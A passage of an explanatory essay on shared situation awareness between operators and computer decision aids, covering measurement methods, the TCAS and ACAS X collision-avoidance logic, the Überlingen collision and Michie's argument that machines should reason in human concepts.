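# Shared situation awareness between operators and decision aids, and whether a machine can shield operators from computational detail

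## Operators, decision aids and shared situation awareness

Shared situation awareness is agreement between two parties on the parts of a situation that both need for their tasks. The idea comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines and with each other, and much of the research on it concerns flight crews, military staffs and other teams of people. Researchers now also apply it to the operator of a technical process and the computer that advises the operator. Power plants, aircraft, air traffic control centres and ships use such computers, whose calculations are often too long for anyone to follow while the process is running. Designers disagree about how much of the calculation, if any, the operator has to see for operator and machine to have shared situation awareness.

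### Supervisory control and the decision aid

An operator is the person responsible for running or supervising a technical process in real time. In a modern plant the operator mostly works through computers, which engineers call supervisory control. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) divides it into two layers. Low-level computers run the fast control loops on the process. A higher-level computer sits between them and the operator, who uses it to plan, instruct the low-level computers, monitor their work, notice when they fail or finish, step in during emergencies and learn from what happened.

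A decision aid is a system that diagnoses, predicts or recommends while a person keeps responsibility for the decision. Sheridan compared it to a research staff that advises, rather than a command staff that carries out actions, and noted that a second human could play the same role, as a coach does for an athlete. When he wrote, such programs were used mainly for problems that could wait, such as medical diagnosis or prospecting for minerals. Engineers were still planning to put them into nuclear control rooms, where time is short and mistakes are dangerous.

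Suppose it is three in the afternoon at a pressurised water reactor. The pressuriser is a tank, part water and part steam, that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure. Its level is 50 percent and has dropped two points in the past hour, although the pumps are feeding in exactly as much water as the plant is letting out. The decision aid diagnoses a small leak, which it places on a sampling line. It forecasts that the level will reach 20 percent, the level at which the plant switches off the tank's heaters, at six the next morning. It recommends closing the valve on the sampling line. This is not an emergency, but the operator still has to decide whether to close the valve.

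### Perceiving, understanding and projecting

The engineer Mica Endsley gave situation awareness its standard definition in 1988, and the National Academies' *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022) still starts from it. The definition has three levels. Perception, level 1, is taking in the elements that matter, which here are the falling level, the balanced flows and the temperature of the cooling water. Comprehension, level 2, is understanding what they mean together. Water shrinks as it cools, so a falling level can be harmless, but this afternoon the temperature is steady and the flows balance, so water must be escaping. A trainee may read every gauge as accurately as a veteran and still miss the leak. Projection, level 3, is predicting what comes next, which here is that the heaters will go off at about six in the morning, or sooner if the leak grows.

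The levels are easy to mistake for steps in time. Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, report a long-standing objection that the three levels oversimplify overlapping processes. On a rival account, people's expectations guide what they look for, and what they find changes those expectations. For example, an operator who suspects a leak will check the drains, while one who suspects a bad gauge will compare it with its neighbour. This account seems right about how people become aware of something, but it barely weakens the case for using the levels as a list of the kinds of awareness people need to end up with, which is how designers and experimenters mostly use them.

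Charles Billings's distinction between ideal, attainable and actual awareness bears more directly on what a display should contain. He drew it in the opening commentary of Garland and Endsley's conference volume, *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995). Attainable awareness is what a perfect observer could get from the available information. If operators regularly fall short of it, the fault lies in how the plant presents information or in how it trains people. If attainable awareness falls short of the ideal, the operator lacks the information or lacks it in a usable form. Billings thought this usually happened because the designer had not expected anyone to need the information, or had deliberately withheld it to stop operators meddling. He counted such gaps among the important causes of opaque automation.

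### What "shared" has meant

Writers on shared awareness seldom define it. In *Defining and Measuring Shared Situational Awareness*, a study for the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA) in the United States, Nofi (2000) cited a political scientist who credited shared awareness with an organisational revolution but never defined it. He found the same failing in "virtually everyone who is doing work on the subject", and collected ten other names then in use for roughly the same thing, from "common understanding" to "coherent tactical picture". He also noticed that the phrase can mean either awareness of a shared situation, where both parties know that they are in the same one, or shared awareness of a situation, where both understand it in the same way. An operator and an aid connected to the same gauges have a situation in common, but they may still disagree about whether there is a leak.

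Endsley defines shared awareness more narrowly than the everyday word "shared" suggests. In the definitions that the National Academies quote, team awareness is the degree to which each member has the awareness that his or her own job requires, and shared awareness is the degree to which members have the same awareness on the requirements they have in common. A team can therefore fail even when one member knows the crucial fact, if the member who needs it does not. Members can also differ on everything outside their common requirements without harm. For example, the chemist at the plant need not know the pressuriser level, and the operator need not know how the chemist prepares a sample.

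Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and their co-workers doubt that people and devices should aim for identical knowledge, even in the part they share. *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*, by Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, proposed in 2006 studying the whole system of people and devices, each holding different but compatible knowledge. In its example of a fire, a handheld gas analyser detects a toxic gas and compares the amount with a threshold. The firefighter carrying it reads the display, sees a danger and heads for the exit. The incident commander sees the firefighter pause in the doorway and orders the crew back to the vehicles. No two of them hold the same picture, and the commander never sees the reading, but the response works because each one passes on enough information for the next to act.

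The same researchers applied the idea in a simulator of a British frigate's operations room at a naval training centre. An observer sat behind a warfare officer, listened to the radio traffic through the officer's console, and noted gestures and handwritten messages. The team then used interviews with an expert to draw a network of the facts that the ship as a whole has to handle in each phase of an attack. Such a network is good for showing where a fact has to travel, but it doesn't show whether any particular officer has the fact right.

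In *State-of-Science*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues later compared the individual, team and system views and argued that the choice should depend on the problem. They used the loss of Air France flight 447 to show the difference. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew did not know why, or that the aircraft had stalled. An investigator can ask what each pilot knew, what the crew knew between them, or what the aircraft and crew together had registered.

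A further tradition speaks of overlapping mental models. A mental model is a person's internal representation of how something works, which the person uses to explain what it is doing and to predict what it will do. Two people share a mental model to the degree that they understand the thing alike. Sheridan extended this to machines, since an aid also contains a model of the process, made of equations, if-then rules or running estimates of quantities that no instrument measures. He called the match between one model and another "calibration", and Sheridan gave formulas for how far it fails. One of them is

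C = Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model under test gives to state i of the world, and qᵢ is the probability that a reference gives to the same state. C is zero when the two agree everywhere. It becomes infinite when the model under test rules out a state that the reference allows.

An investigator can use either the truth or the other party's model as the reference, and the choice can greatly change the score. Suppose the operator and the aid both assign a 90 percent probability to a faulty level gauge and 10 percent to a leak, and there really is a leak. They score C = 0, a perfect match, when compared with each other, but each scores log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits, when compared with the truth. Agreement between operator and machine therefore cannot be the only goal, because they can share their awareness completely and both be mostly wrong.

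### Whether a machine can be aware

Some awareness researchers reject the idea that a device could have any awareness. Billings held that situation awareness is an abstraction that exists in human minds. Stanton and colleagues (2006) attributed some awareness to devices, "at least in the sense that they are holders of contextually-relevant information", and acknowledged in a later review that this claim is particularly controversial. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley reviewed distributed awareness as one of the rivals to her own model and argued that criticisms of her model rested on misreadings.

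Much of this disagreement is about the word "awareness". Nobody supposes that the gas analyser understands poison. An experimenter can check whether an aid's stored readings, diagnoses and forecasts agree with what the operator believes, without deciding whether the aid is aware of anything.

Humr, Canan and Demir (2024) make a more substantial objection in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*. They argue that autonomous systems cannot form shared awareness with people because they lack three things: a range of responses as wide as the range of situations they may meet, the ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and a feedback signal that works as pain and pleasure do. The argument is conceptual and not tested by experiment. The second point looks weak for aids in process plants, since a simulation of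 the cooling circuit can calculate what the level would have been with the valve shut. The first is harder to dismiss, because an aid whose model includes leaks and pump faults but not drifting gauges will misdiagnose a drifting gauge as a leak or a pump fault.

### State, plan and limits

That last case suggests separating agreement about the state of the process from agreement about the plan. The operator and the aid may both correctly judge that the level is falling and water is escaping through the sampling line, yet disagree about what to do. The aid recommends closing the line now, but the operator means to keep it open until the chemists draw a sample at four. A display that showed only the state of the plant would not reveal this disagreement.

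The operator and the aid also need information about each other's limits. If the aid relies on a single level gauge, the operator should know that, because the program could not distinguish a faulty gauge from lost water. The aid may need some estimate of how busy the operator is, so that it does not display advice while the operator is dealing with something more urgent. The National Academies call for all of this when they list the models that people and AI systems need: a model of the task, including its goals, plans and current status, a model of the teammate, and a model of oneself. They call the machine's record of its own performance and limitations "AI self-awareness", and add in a footnote that the term implies no form of consciousness.

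Knowledge of limits requires the operator to know where the aid is likely to be wrong, and the aid to have information about where the operator is likely to be wrong. Unlike the other elements of shared situation awareness, it does not require both to have the same picture of the plant.

### Raw computation and the substantive model

Raw computation consists of the steps and quantities a program uses to reach its output, such as search trees, table entries, weights and cost values. A substantive model describes the controlled process in terms an operator can reason with, namely its goals, causes and limits.

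The aid might have found the leak by simulating the cooling circuit four hundred times, with leaks of different sizes in different places, and scoring each run by how far its predicted readings were from the real ones. The raw computation would be the four hundred runs, the weight given to each instrument's error, and the scores, the lowest perhaps 0.037. The substantive model is much shorter: inflow equals outflow, the temperature is steady and the level is falling, so water is leaving by some other route, and if the level drops below 20 percent, the heaters will no longer be safely covered.

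With the short account, the operator can answer questions that the aid did not address. If the leak is in the sampling line, closing the valve for half an hour should stop the level falling; if it keeps falling, the leak is somewhere else. The operator could not work this out from the number 0.037. Some details of the computation are still useful to the operator, though. If the second-best run scored 0.038 and put the leak in a pump seal, the operator would certainly want to know that two places fit the readings almost equally well, and somebody has to design the aid to report this in those terms instead of as scores.

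A machine's computations can overlap with an operator's understanding. A program may contain the balance of water in and water out as one of the equations in Sheridan's internal model, in which case part of what it computes is already in a form that an operator could use. The review by Stanton and colleagues cites evidence that the better someone understands a situation, the more economical their understanding is and the less it matches the situation item by item. Experts leave most things out, which is a reason not to require operators to follow every step. But leaving things out is also risky, because the omitted details may include a faulty gauge.

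### How researchers measure awareness

Most experiments measure awareness by asking operators questions. The best-known method is a freeze-probe test, Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter stops a simulation at a moment the operators cannot predict, hides the displays and asks about the situation at that point. According to Endsley's chapter in Garland and Endsley, the experimenter marks each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the simulator's record, allowing some tolerance. For example, a groundspeed within 10 miles per hour of the true one might be marked right. If the simulator's record doesn't contain the answer, as with questions about meaning or the future, an expert who has all the information supplies it.

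Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø describe a version for nuclear control rooms in the same volume. It covers 35 quantities in the plant and asks about each in the past, the present and the near future, which makes 105 possible questions, and the computer picks twelve of them at each stop. One asks how the pressuriser level will develop over the next few minutes, which is projection in Endsley's sense. The answers fall into four classes. An operator who reports a real drift scores a hit, and one who overlooks it a miss; reporting a drift that did not happen is a false alarm, and correctly reporting none is a correct rejection. From the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F comes a measure of sensitivity, A′, whose usual formula, when H is at least as large as F, is

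A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

If six of the twelve quantities drifted and the operator caught five, with one false alarm among the other six, A′ is 0.9. Someone who answers at random has equal rates of hits and false alarms and scores 0.5, so reporting drift in every quantity does not raise the score. In early trials, a licensed crew from the Loviisa plant in Finland scored significantly higher than unlicensed test subjects.

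Stopping a simulation to question pilots might change what the stop is meant to measure. Endsley had six former fighter pilots fly 90 simulated missions. Some missions were stopped, in some the pilots expected a possible stop that never came, and in the rest there was neither a stop nor the expectation of one. Endsley found no significant difference in aircraft shot down or lost, but with only six pilots, the study could easily have missed a small effect. The result also covers only combat performance, so a question about an aircraft the pilot had forgotten may still remind the pilot to look for it.

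In other tests, operators answer questions while the task continues. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the displays stay visible, operators can delay answering until they have time, and the experimenter records the speed and accuracy of each answer. This method suits work that nobody can pause. But operators can look up the answers, and because they tend to respond when they are less busy, the test tends to measure their awareness at easier moments.

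Self-rating is the easiest method. After the task, operators fill in a scale such as the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). However, operators who have lost track of the situation but feel sure they understand it will give themselves high scores. This is the worst case in a grid that Nofi took from the psychologist Barry McGuinness, which compares what operators know with what they think they know.

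Moens and colleagues combined 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies and 38 measuring tools. The tools also include observer ratings and bodily signals such as eye movements. They recommend SAGAT as the best current practice. In 152 studies where theory predicted a difference in awareness between conditions, SAGAT detected it in 85.5 percent, and in 94 percent of the 64 studies that ran the test as intended. The figure for SPAM was 64 percent. SPAM's questions hurt performance or raised workload in six of 15 studies, while SAGAT's did so in none of 11. Self-ratings mostly did not correlate with either test and appear to reflect confidence and workload.

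The recommendation is weaker than these percentages make it look. The evidence for SAGAT's validity comes from Endsley's own reviews, as Moens and colleagues point out, although those reviews draw on more than 200 studies by many researchers. Published studies may also have used better questions than the average user will write.

The evidence for reliability is weaker. In one study of nursing students, Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely answers to a test's questions correlate, ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. Researchers usually want at least 0.70. *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers* lists values of 0.64 and 0.76 from two further studies and grades both as very low-quality evidence. A low alpha may matter less here than in a personality test, since an operator can know the level without knowing the temperature. But there is very little evidence that the same operator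 would score the same on another day; Endsley cites a study of four people.

Moens and colleagues therefore insist on a detailed procedure. Experimenters should provide three to five practice runs. Each scenario should have at least two or three stops, at random times and three to six minutes apart, with none in the first three minutes. Each stop should include about 10 to 15 questions and last no longer than two minutes. Experimenters should not add the three levels of awareness into one score. This care is worthwhile if awareness matters for the work, and *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance.

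The scored questions in the nuclear test are all about the plant, so an operator could answer every one correctly without knowing what the decision aid is recommending or which gauge it depends on. Researchers have measured shared awareness in human teams by comparing members' answers. They could compare an operator's answers with the aid's logged estimates in the same way, though they would need separate questions about plans and limits.

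### Five answers

Proposals for what the operator should see fall into five groups. The first, seeing-through transparency, would hide the computation so that the operator seems to deal with the task directly. The second comes from the computer scientist Donald Michie, who wanted machines to reason in human concepts and stay inside the "human window", the range of memory use and calculation within which people can follow a program's reasoning. The third, ecological interface design, would show the controlled process instead of the program, with the process's goals, physical laws and limits readable at a glance. The fourth, seeing-into transparency, would show the machine's own goals, activity, reasons and limits, and is what "transparency" alone usually means. The fifth is that the aid should inform without recommending. In the control room, it would report the falling level, the balanced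 flows and the forecast for six in the morning, and the operator would decide what to do with the valve.

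## The case for hiding the computation from the operator

The case for hiding a machine's computation starts with the operator's limited attention. Every new panel adds to what the operator must scan, and an operator reading about how the decision aid weighed its evidence is not watching the plant. Extra information can even reduce what operators understand, as the flood of alarms at Three Mile Island did in 1979. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, predict that a radical policy of showing operators the workings of advanced automation "will almost certainly result in information overload". They cite a 2009 experiment in a Norwegian control-room simulator, where such displays distracted operators from their main tasks.

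Time pressure is another reason to hide the computation. Some decisions must be carried out in less time than an operator would need to read the reasons for them, and in those cases even an excellent explanation is useless.

### Two opposite meanings of transparency

Engineers who build remote-controlled machinery call a system transparent when the operator stops noticing it. Someone using a robot arm to turn a valve on the seabed wants to feel that they are turning the valve themselves, so every reminder of the software in between is a flaw. Designers of computer networks and mobile phone systems use the word in the same way. In human factors, it usually means the opposite: the operator can see how the automation works.

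Skraaning and colleagues call the first meaning seeing-through transparency and the second seeing-into transparency. They contrast the two because a buyer who asks for "transparent" automation could get either one, and the two require opposite things of the display. They would prefer to call the second "apparency", a word Sheridan and a co-author coined in the 1970s, but it has not caught on.

The distinction also separates deliberate hiding from unavoidable obscurity. The workings of a neural network that nobody can interpret are hidden from its operator because its designers have no choice. In seeing-through design, the engineers understand the system and judge it robust enough that the operator doesn't need to. Skraaning and colleagues give the example of fly-by-wire controls. The pilot moves the stick, computers work out how to move the control surfaces, and the pilot has the impression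 of simply flying.

The clearest success that Skraaning and colleagues cite is electronic stability control in cars. It detects that a car is starting to skid and silently brakes individual wheels to bring it back towards the direction in which the driver is steering. They credit it with saving thousands of lives a year and see little technical reason to show drivers how it works. That seems right, since a driver in a skid has no time to read an explanation and can't brake wheels individually.

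The lives saved are evidence that stability control works, but only indirect evidence that hiding it from the driver is best. A driver who doesn't notice the car correcting itself may also not notice that the road is icy. Although the designers hid the calculation, they included a warning light that comes on when the system fails.

### Collision avoidance by rules

Airliners are a harder test because the pilot has to act on what the computer works out. TCAS II, a version of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, is a last defence when air traffic control and the pilots' own eyes have failed to keep two aircraft apart. The US Congress required it after a 1986 collision over Cerritos, California, and large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide now carry it or an approved equivalent.

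*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how an aircraft's collision avoidance unit works. The unit sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates their range, bearing and altitude from the replies. For each one, it extends both flight paths in straight lines to find how soon the two aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will then be. If the time and distance are both small, it simulates a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot starts to respond after five seconds. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest rate of climb or descent that gives enough. The two aircraft exchange messages so that one goes up and the other goes down. If both units pick the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher identification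 number has to reverse.

The pilot sees almost none of this. First a voice announces "Traffic, Traffic", and the cockpit's traffic display highlights the other aircraft. If the danger grows, the voice announces "Climb, Climb" or another short command, which engineers call a resolution advisory. The vertical speed indicator shows a red zone of rates to avoid and a green zone to fly in. Once the danger has passed, the pilot hears "Clear of Conflict". The pilot never sees the predicted miss distance, the manoeuvres the program rejected or why it rejected them.

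Time spent reading an explanation can leave a pilot too little time to avoid another aircraft. Suppose two aircraft are approaching head-on at the same altitude, and one pilot gets an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute 26 seconds before they would meet, which is about when TCAS alerts begin in such an encounter. If the pilot starts to pull up after the five seconds that the designers assume, with a quarter of a g of acceleration, the aircraft climbs roughly 490 feet before they pass. Each further second of delay reduces the climb by 25 feet, so another ten seconds spent reading a forty-word explanation would cut it to about 240 feet. Five more seconds of doubt would leave about 110 feet. Engineers count anything under 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally as a near mid-air collision.

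### From rules to a table

The steps of TCAS II sound simple, but engineers added many hand-written rules to cope with noisy sensors, slow pilots and encounters with several aircraft at once. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that the latest revision took nearly six years, although it changed only a few things. In 2009 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on a replacement called ACAS X, a family of systems that includes ACAS Xa, intended for airliners, and others for helicopters and drones.

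In ACAS X, a numeric table replaces the hand-written rules. Its designers describe an encounter as a set of perhaps ten million states, each a combination of the aircraft's positions and speeds. For each state and each possible advisory, a statistical model gives the probabilities of the states that could follow a moment later, including those that follow when a pilot is slow to respond. The designers also set penalties, very high for a near collision and low for disturbing the pilots. For each state, the computer then looks for the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

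It does this by dynamic programming, which means starting at the moment of possible collision and working backwards. In symbols,

V(s, t) = minₐ [ c(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, t − 1) ]

Here V(s, t) is the expected cost of being in state s with t steps left, and a is the choice of advisory, which may be none. The term c(s, a) is the immediate cost of a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next.

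Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an advisory carries a penalty of 10. One step before the possible collision, two aircraft are at the same altitude. With no advisory, the chance of a collision is 60 percent, so the expected penalty is 600. With an advisory to climb, the chance is 10 percent, because the pilot may not respond in time, and the expected penalty is 10 + 100 = 110. The table stores "climb" and 110 for that state. In another state, the aircraft are well separated, and the chance of a collision without an advisory is 0.5 percent. The expected penalty is then 5, which is less than the penalty for the advisory alone, so the table stores "no advisory" and 5. The computer uses 110 and 5 to work out the expected penalties one step earlier, and continues back through the encounter. Ken Thompson used a similar backward calculation to build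 tables for chess endings.

Kochenderfer and colleagues point out that such an encounter has more possible paths than the universe has particles. Dynamic programming doesn't need to list them, and it produced the table, which took up about 300 megabytes, in about ten minutes on a desktop computer. Once a second in flight, the unit estimates which states the aircraft might be in, looks them up in the table and selects an advisory.

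Some entries puzzle even experts. When two aircraft are nearly level, the best action is sometimes to wait, because it may soon be clearer which will end up above the other, and an early command might have to be reversed. In plots from a simplified model, this delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. The reason is easy to follow when explained on the ground, but a pilot in flight could not work it out from the table's values.

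### Fitting the table to the pilot

A table that minimises cost suits pilots only if the costs are well chosen. Holland and colleagues adjusted them over fifteen months and nine versions. All nine versions were safer than TCAS in simulation, but no crew could have accepted the first, which reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it produced ten reversals in 21 seconds, so the pilots would have heard repeated contradictory commands, and it still failed to keep the aircraft apart.

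The engineers raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite. They counted a reversal as acceptable only if the other aircraft had manoeuvred into danger after the first advisory, since otherwise the first advisory should have been different. They also added a penalty that grew with the difference between the climb or descent rate an advisory required and the aircraft's current rate. The optimiser therefore tended to choose commands that pilots were likely to be carrying out anyway. Pilots also dislike climbing towards an aircraft above them, even when that is the safest course. The first version issued advisories for such crossings 54 percent more often than TCAS, and the ninth did so 53 percent less often than TCAS.

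In one encounter that the team replayed, an aircraft is descending to level off 500 feet from another. TCAS commands a descent through the other aircraft's altitude, reverses to a climb, and then commands a level-off. ACAS X waits slightly longer and issues a single command to level off, which the crew already planned to do. Across all the simulations, the ninth version of ACAS X produced about two thirds fewer reversals than TCAS and a 59 percent lower risk of a near mid-air collision.

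The designers kept the same set of alerts as TCAS, so the commands did not change. The European ATM Master Plan, which sets out the modernisation of air traffic management, also describes ACAS Xa as leaving the cockpit interface unchanged. A pilot could therefore move from an aircraft with hand-written rules to one with a computed table and hear the same words. This is the best evidence for shielding in the example, because the engineers replaced the entire computation without changing the pilot's part.

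The engineers still had to understand the table on the pilot's behalf, months or years before the flight. They plotted its advice for each altitude and time, inspected hundreds of individual encounters and had pilots fly different versions in a simulator.

### Adoption by 2026

ACAS X has arrived later than its supporters hoped. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, Europe's air traffic research partnership, expected airlines to start fitting it voluntarily between 2020 and 2023. In September 2023, the FAA's Maggard (2023) reported in *Collision Avoidance Systems* that US rules already allowed ACAS Xa but that no manufacturer had applied to certify a unit. The European Union followed on 10 March 2025, and larger aircraft there may now carry either ACAS Xa or the latest version of the older system, according to Aviacionline's *EU Updates Air Transport Regulations to Allow Advanced Collision Avoidance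 Systems*.

Airlines on both sides of the Atlantic may therefore use ACAS Xa but don't have to. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes it as already replacing TCAS II when airlines refit their aircraft, but gives no numbers, and the European plan allows until the end of 2035 for the change. Walsh (2026) reported in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* that congressional leaders announced a compromise bill on 7 December 2026 that would direct the FAA to plan for advancing ACAS X. Neither chamber had yet voted on it. ACAS X thus lacks the long safety record in service that TCAS II has, and the case for it still rests mainly on simulation and flight tests.

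### Überlingen

Holland and colleagues' comparisons used a standard pilot-response model in which the pilot follows the advisory. On 1 July 2002, the crew of a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner did not. The Tupolev and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at the same altitude over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The air traffic controller noticed the conflict late and instructed the Tupolev's crew to descend. Moments later, TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The 757's crew followed the advisory, while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

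FlightGlobal recalls that in 2001 the crew of a Japan Airlines 747 over Shizuoka had also at first followed the controller rather than the machine. The 747 missed another of the airline's jets by a few metres. The two aircraft were carrying 677 people.

Opponents of hiding can argue that the crew might have followed the advisory to climb if the cockpit had shown the reason for it. When a pilot hears "climb" from a loudspeaker and "descend" from a person, with no reasons to weigh, it is natural to trust the person. Those who favour hiding can answer that the crew had only seconds, and that the problem was having a choice at all. The two aircraft's units coordinate their advisories, so a crew that disobeys its own can make the other crew's correct advisory fatal. On this view, pilots need to learn a settled rule about whom to obey long before the flight. Under international procedures, pilots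 must now follow the advisory when a controller's instruction conflicts with it.

I find no way around the arithmetic of the climb: reasons on a screen could hardly have been read in time.

 The rule also has a price, since a crew that has learned to obey without reasons will obey a wrong advisory too.

An aid that hides its reasons to get quick obedience still has to allow for people who disobey. Kochenderfer and colleagues argue that TCAS could have prevented the collision by detecting that the Tupolev was not complying and reversing the 757's advisory to a climb. The logic at the time did not allow that reversal, and engineers later modified it.

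The controller's radar screen did not show TCAS advisories, so the controller could learn of one only if a pilot reported it by radio. The controller knew that the aircraft were converging, as TCAS had detected, but could not see which maneuvers it had advised. The word "climb" next to the Tupolev's symbol would have revealed the contradiction without showing any of the computation. It is uncertain whether a busy controller would have noticed it and corrected the instruction in time. Still, the case for hiding the computation does not require designers to hide the program's output from the other people directing the same aircraft.

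### When hiding is thought safe

Skraaning and colleagues found no established guidance for choosing between seeing-through and seeing-into design. Defenders of hiding the computation show only through examples when they think it is safe, and nobody has tested the implied conditions as a set.

The task should be narrow. TCAS issues commands to climb, descend or hold a vertical rate, never to turn, and it is a last resort after other means of separation have failed. Its limits can still surprise people. Both TCAS and ACAS Xa withhold resolution advisories near the ground. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, an FAA manager told investigators that either system would have given only a traffic alert at that height. An early version of ACAS X issued 38 percent more advisories than TCAS during approaches to parallel runways because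 its designers had not included such approaches in the model. Engineers later built a separate table for them.

Defenders also want tested reliability. *ACAS X*, by MGHPCC, the computing centre that hosted some of the work, mentions billions of simulated flight hours. The older system, TCAS, has a record in service. In *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, Kuchar and Drumm (2007) found that the rate of mid-air collisions among jet airliners had fallen by a factor of ten since 1970, to about one in 100 million flight hours, while annual flying had more than quadrupled. Not all of this improvement is due to TCAS, because radar and air traffic control also improved over those years. Few decision aids in power plants could have a comparable record, since serious faults are rare and plants differ.

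A well-tested program can still do harm if its inputs are wrong, as hidden flight-control software did in the Boeing 737 MAX when a sensor failed. Skraaning and colleagues speculate that hiding that software might have been safe if it had acted only on consistent readings from several sensors. TCAS also depends on its inputs, which come from working transponders. In 2006 the crew of an Embraer jet over Brazil did not realise that their transponder and TCAS were off. Neither they nor the crew of an approaching Boeing 737 received an advisory, and everyone on the 737 died in the collision. Maggard quotes the FAA's position that crews should learn "promptly and conspicuously" when TCAS stops working. A system can therefore hide its computation from operators and still show them whether it is working, and the case for hiding the computation probably depends on its doing so.

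Finally, the operator should not be expected to take over the hidden task. A driver never has to brake a single wheel by hand, and a pilot never has to redo the search for the best manoeuvre, although the pilot keeps full authority over the aircraft. The aid in the nuclear control room fails this condition because, if its diagnosis proves wrong, the operator has to take over the search for the leak and will need to know what the diagnosis was based on. The argument from time does not apply there, since fifteen hours remain before the heaters switch off, and the argument from attention supports giving the operator a short account of the leak rather than none.

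## The case for machines that reason in human concepts

Donald Michie, who headed a department of machine intelligence at Edinburgh, thought that the way a program represents its problem determines whether an operator can know what a diagnosis is based on, and that designers choose this representation long before anyone draws a screen. Michie and Johnston (1984) made his case to general readers in *The Creative Computer*. They had in mind Three Mile Island and a Dutch steel mill, where operators lost track of what automated equipment was doing, but their main demonstration comes from chess. Chess suits the purpose because the player and the program have the same information about the board, so if the player can't follow the program, the problem is one of comprehension rather than perception.

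### Thompson's table

In 1977 Ken Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories brought a chess program to a computing congress in Toronto. It played one ending, king and queen against king and rook, from a table that listed the best move for each of about four million positions. The computer had found these moves by a backward calculation like the one behind ACAS X. With perfect play the queen's side wins from all but a few starting positions, and masters ordinarily expect to win it against anyone. The program played the rook's side and always made the move that delayed defeat the longest.

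Thompson invited two International Masters, former world correspondence champion Hans Berliner and Canadian champion Lawrence Day, to try to win with the queen. They tried many times and failed, although every position they faced was a win for their side. Players learn to keep the king and rook together in this ending because the rook needs the king's protection. The program repeatedly separated them wherever the table contained a narrow line of play that made it safe.

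The two masters wanted to know the strategy behind these moves, but neither the program nor Thompson could supply one. The table contained positions and moves but no goals, risks or themes, so it had no advice such as "drive the enemy king to the edge of the board". Thompson knew exactly how the computer had made the table, but this didn't help him explain the strategy. Michie and Johnston compare the computer to a schoolchild who squares every number that might come up and then looks up square roots in the list. The list shows that the root of 961 is 31, but nobody could learn from it how to work out a root.

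The masters struggled partly because the defence was perfect. A program that could explain every move might have held out just as long, so the demonstration doesn't prove that an explanation would have won them the game. But it does show that a program can answer every question in its field correctly without containing anything an expert would recognise as a reason.

### Too little and too much

Thompson's program did almost no calculating during play because the table already held the answers. Most chess programs of the time instead stored little and searched ahead through a branching tree of moves and replies. Such a program can produce a full record of how it chose its move by printing the tree.

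No one could read a printout of a deep search tree, which Michie and Johnston estimate might contain a million positions, or a hundred million. They also estimate that a person makes about 18 mental discriminations per second and holds about seven items in short-term memory. Checking a million positions at that rate would take more than fifteen hours without a break. A deep search therefore gives its user too much to reason with, while a look-up table gives too little.

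Michie and Johnston arrange programs along a line from heavy calculation with little memory to heavy memory with little calculation. The human window is the narrow band between the two ends that a person can match. They treat performance separately, so a weak program can lie outside the window, and they allow that a powerful one could lie inside it.

But size alone does not determine whether a person can understand a program. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, examines far fewer positions per second than older engines did and judges them with a neural network. That puts it closer to the middle of the line than a brute-force engine, but the numbers in its network are no easier to read than Thompson's entries. Michie and Johnston's second condition covers this case by requiring the program to hold its information in a form that a person recognises as a familiar concept. Their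 argument depends more on this condition than on the first, though it is much harder to measure than memory or speed.

### Why a friendly front end may not help

Michie and Johnston think that adding a layer to explain an otherwise unchanged program fails when the subject is complex. They compare it to giving powerful telescopes to people in Dover who want to see the Eiffel Tower, which the curve of the earth hides. The layer can only present what the program contains, so it cannot present goals or causes if the program contains none. Since "people's mental structures cannot be changed", they conclude that designers have to change the machine's.

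Michie had named the problem a year earlier in a report for the European Community, written with the chess player Danny Kopec. The Chessprogramming wiki lists the report's title as *Mismatch between machine representations and human concepts*.

The argument is convincing for Thompson's table and the one in ACAS X, but less so when extended to every kind of calculation that people can't do in their heads. Michie and Johnston put the differential equations of weather forecasting in the same class as Thompson's table, but the quantities in those equations are pressure, temperature and wind, which forecasters already think in. Similarly, the decision aid's four hundred simulated runs are about water levels and leak sizes. A front end can use the program's intermediate quantities when they mean something to the operator, even if there are far too many of them.

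### What readability costs, and who can do without it

Michie and Johnston accept that a program built for people will often perform worse than one built for the machine, and argue that "performance must be sacrificed for the sake of transparency". They think this loss is acceptable because the cost of computers keeps falling while the cost of people does not.

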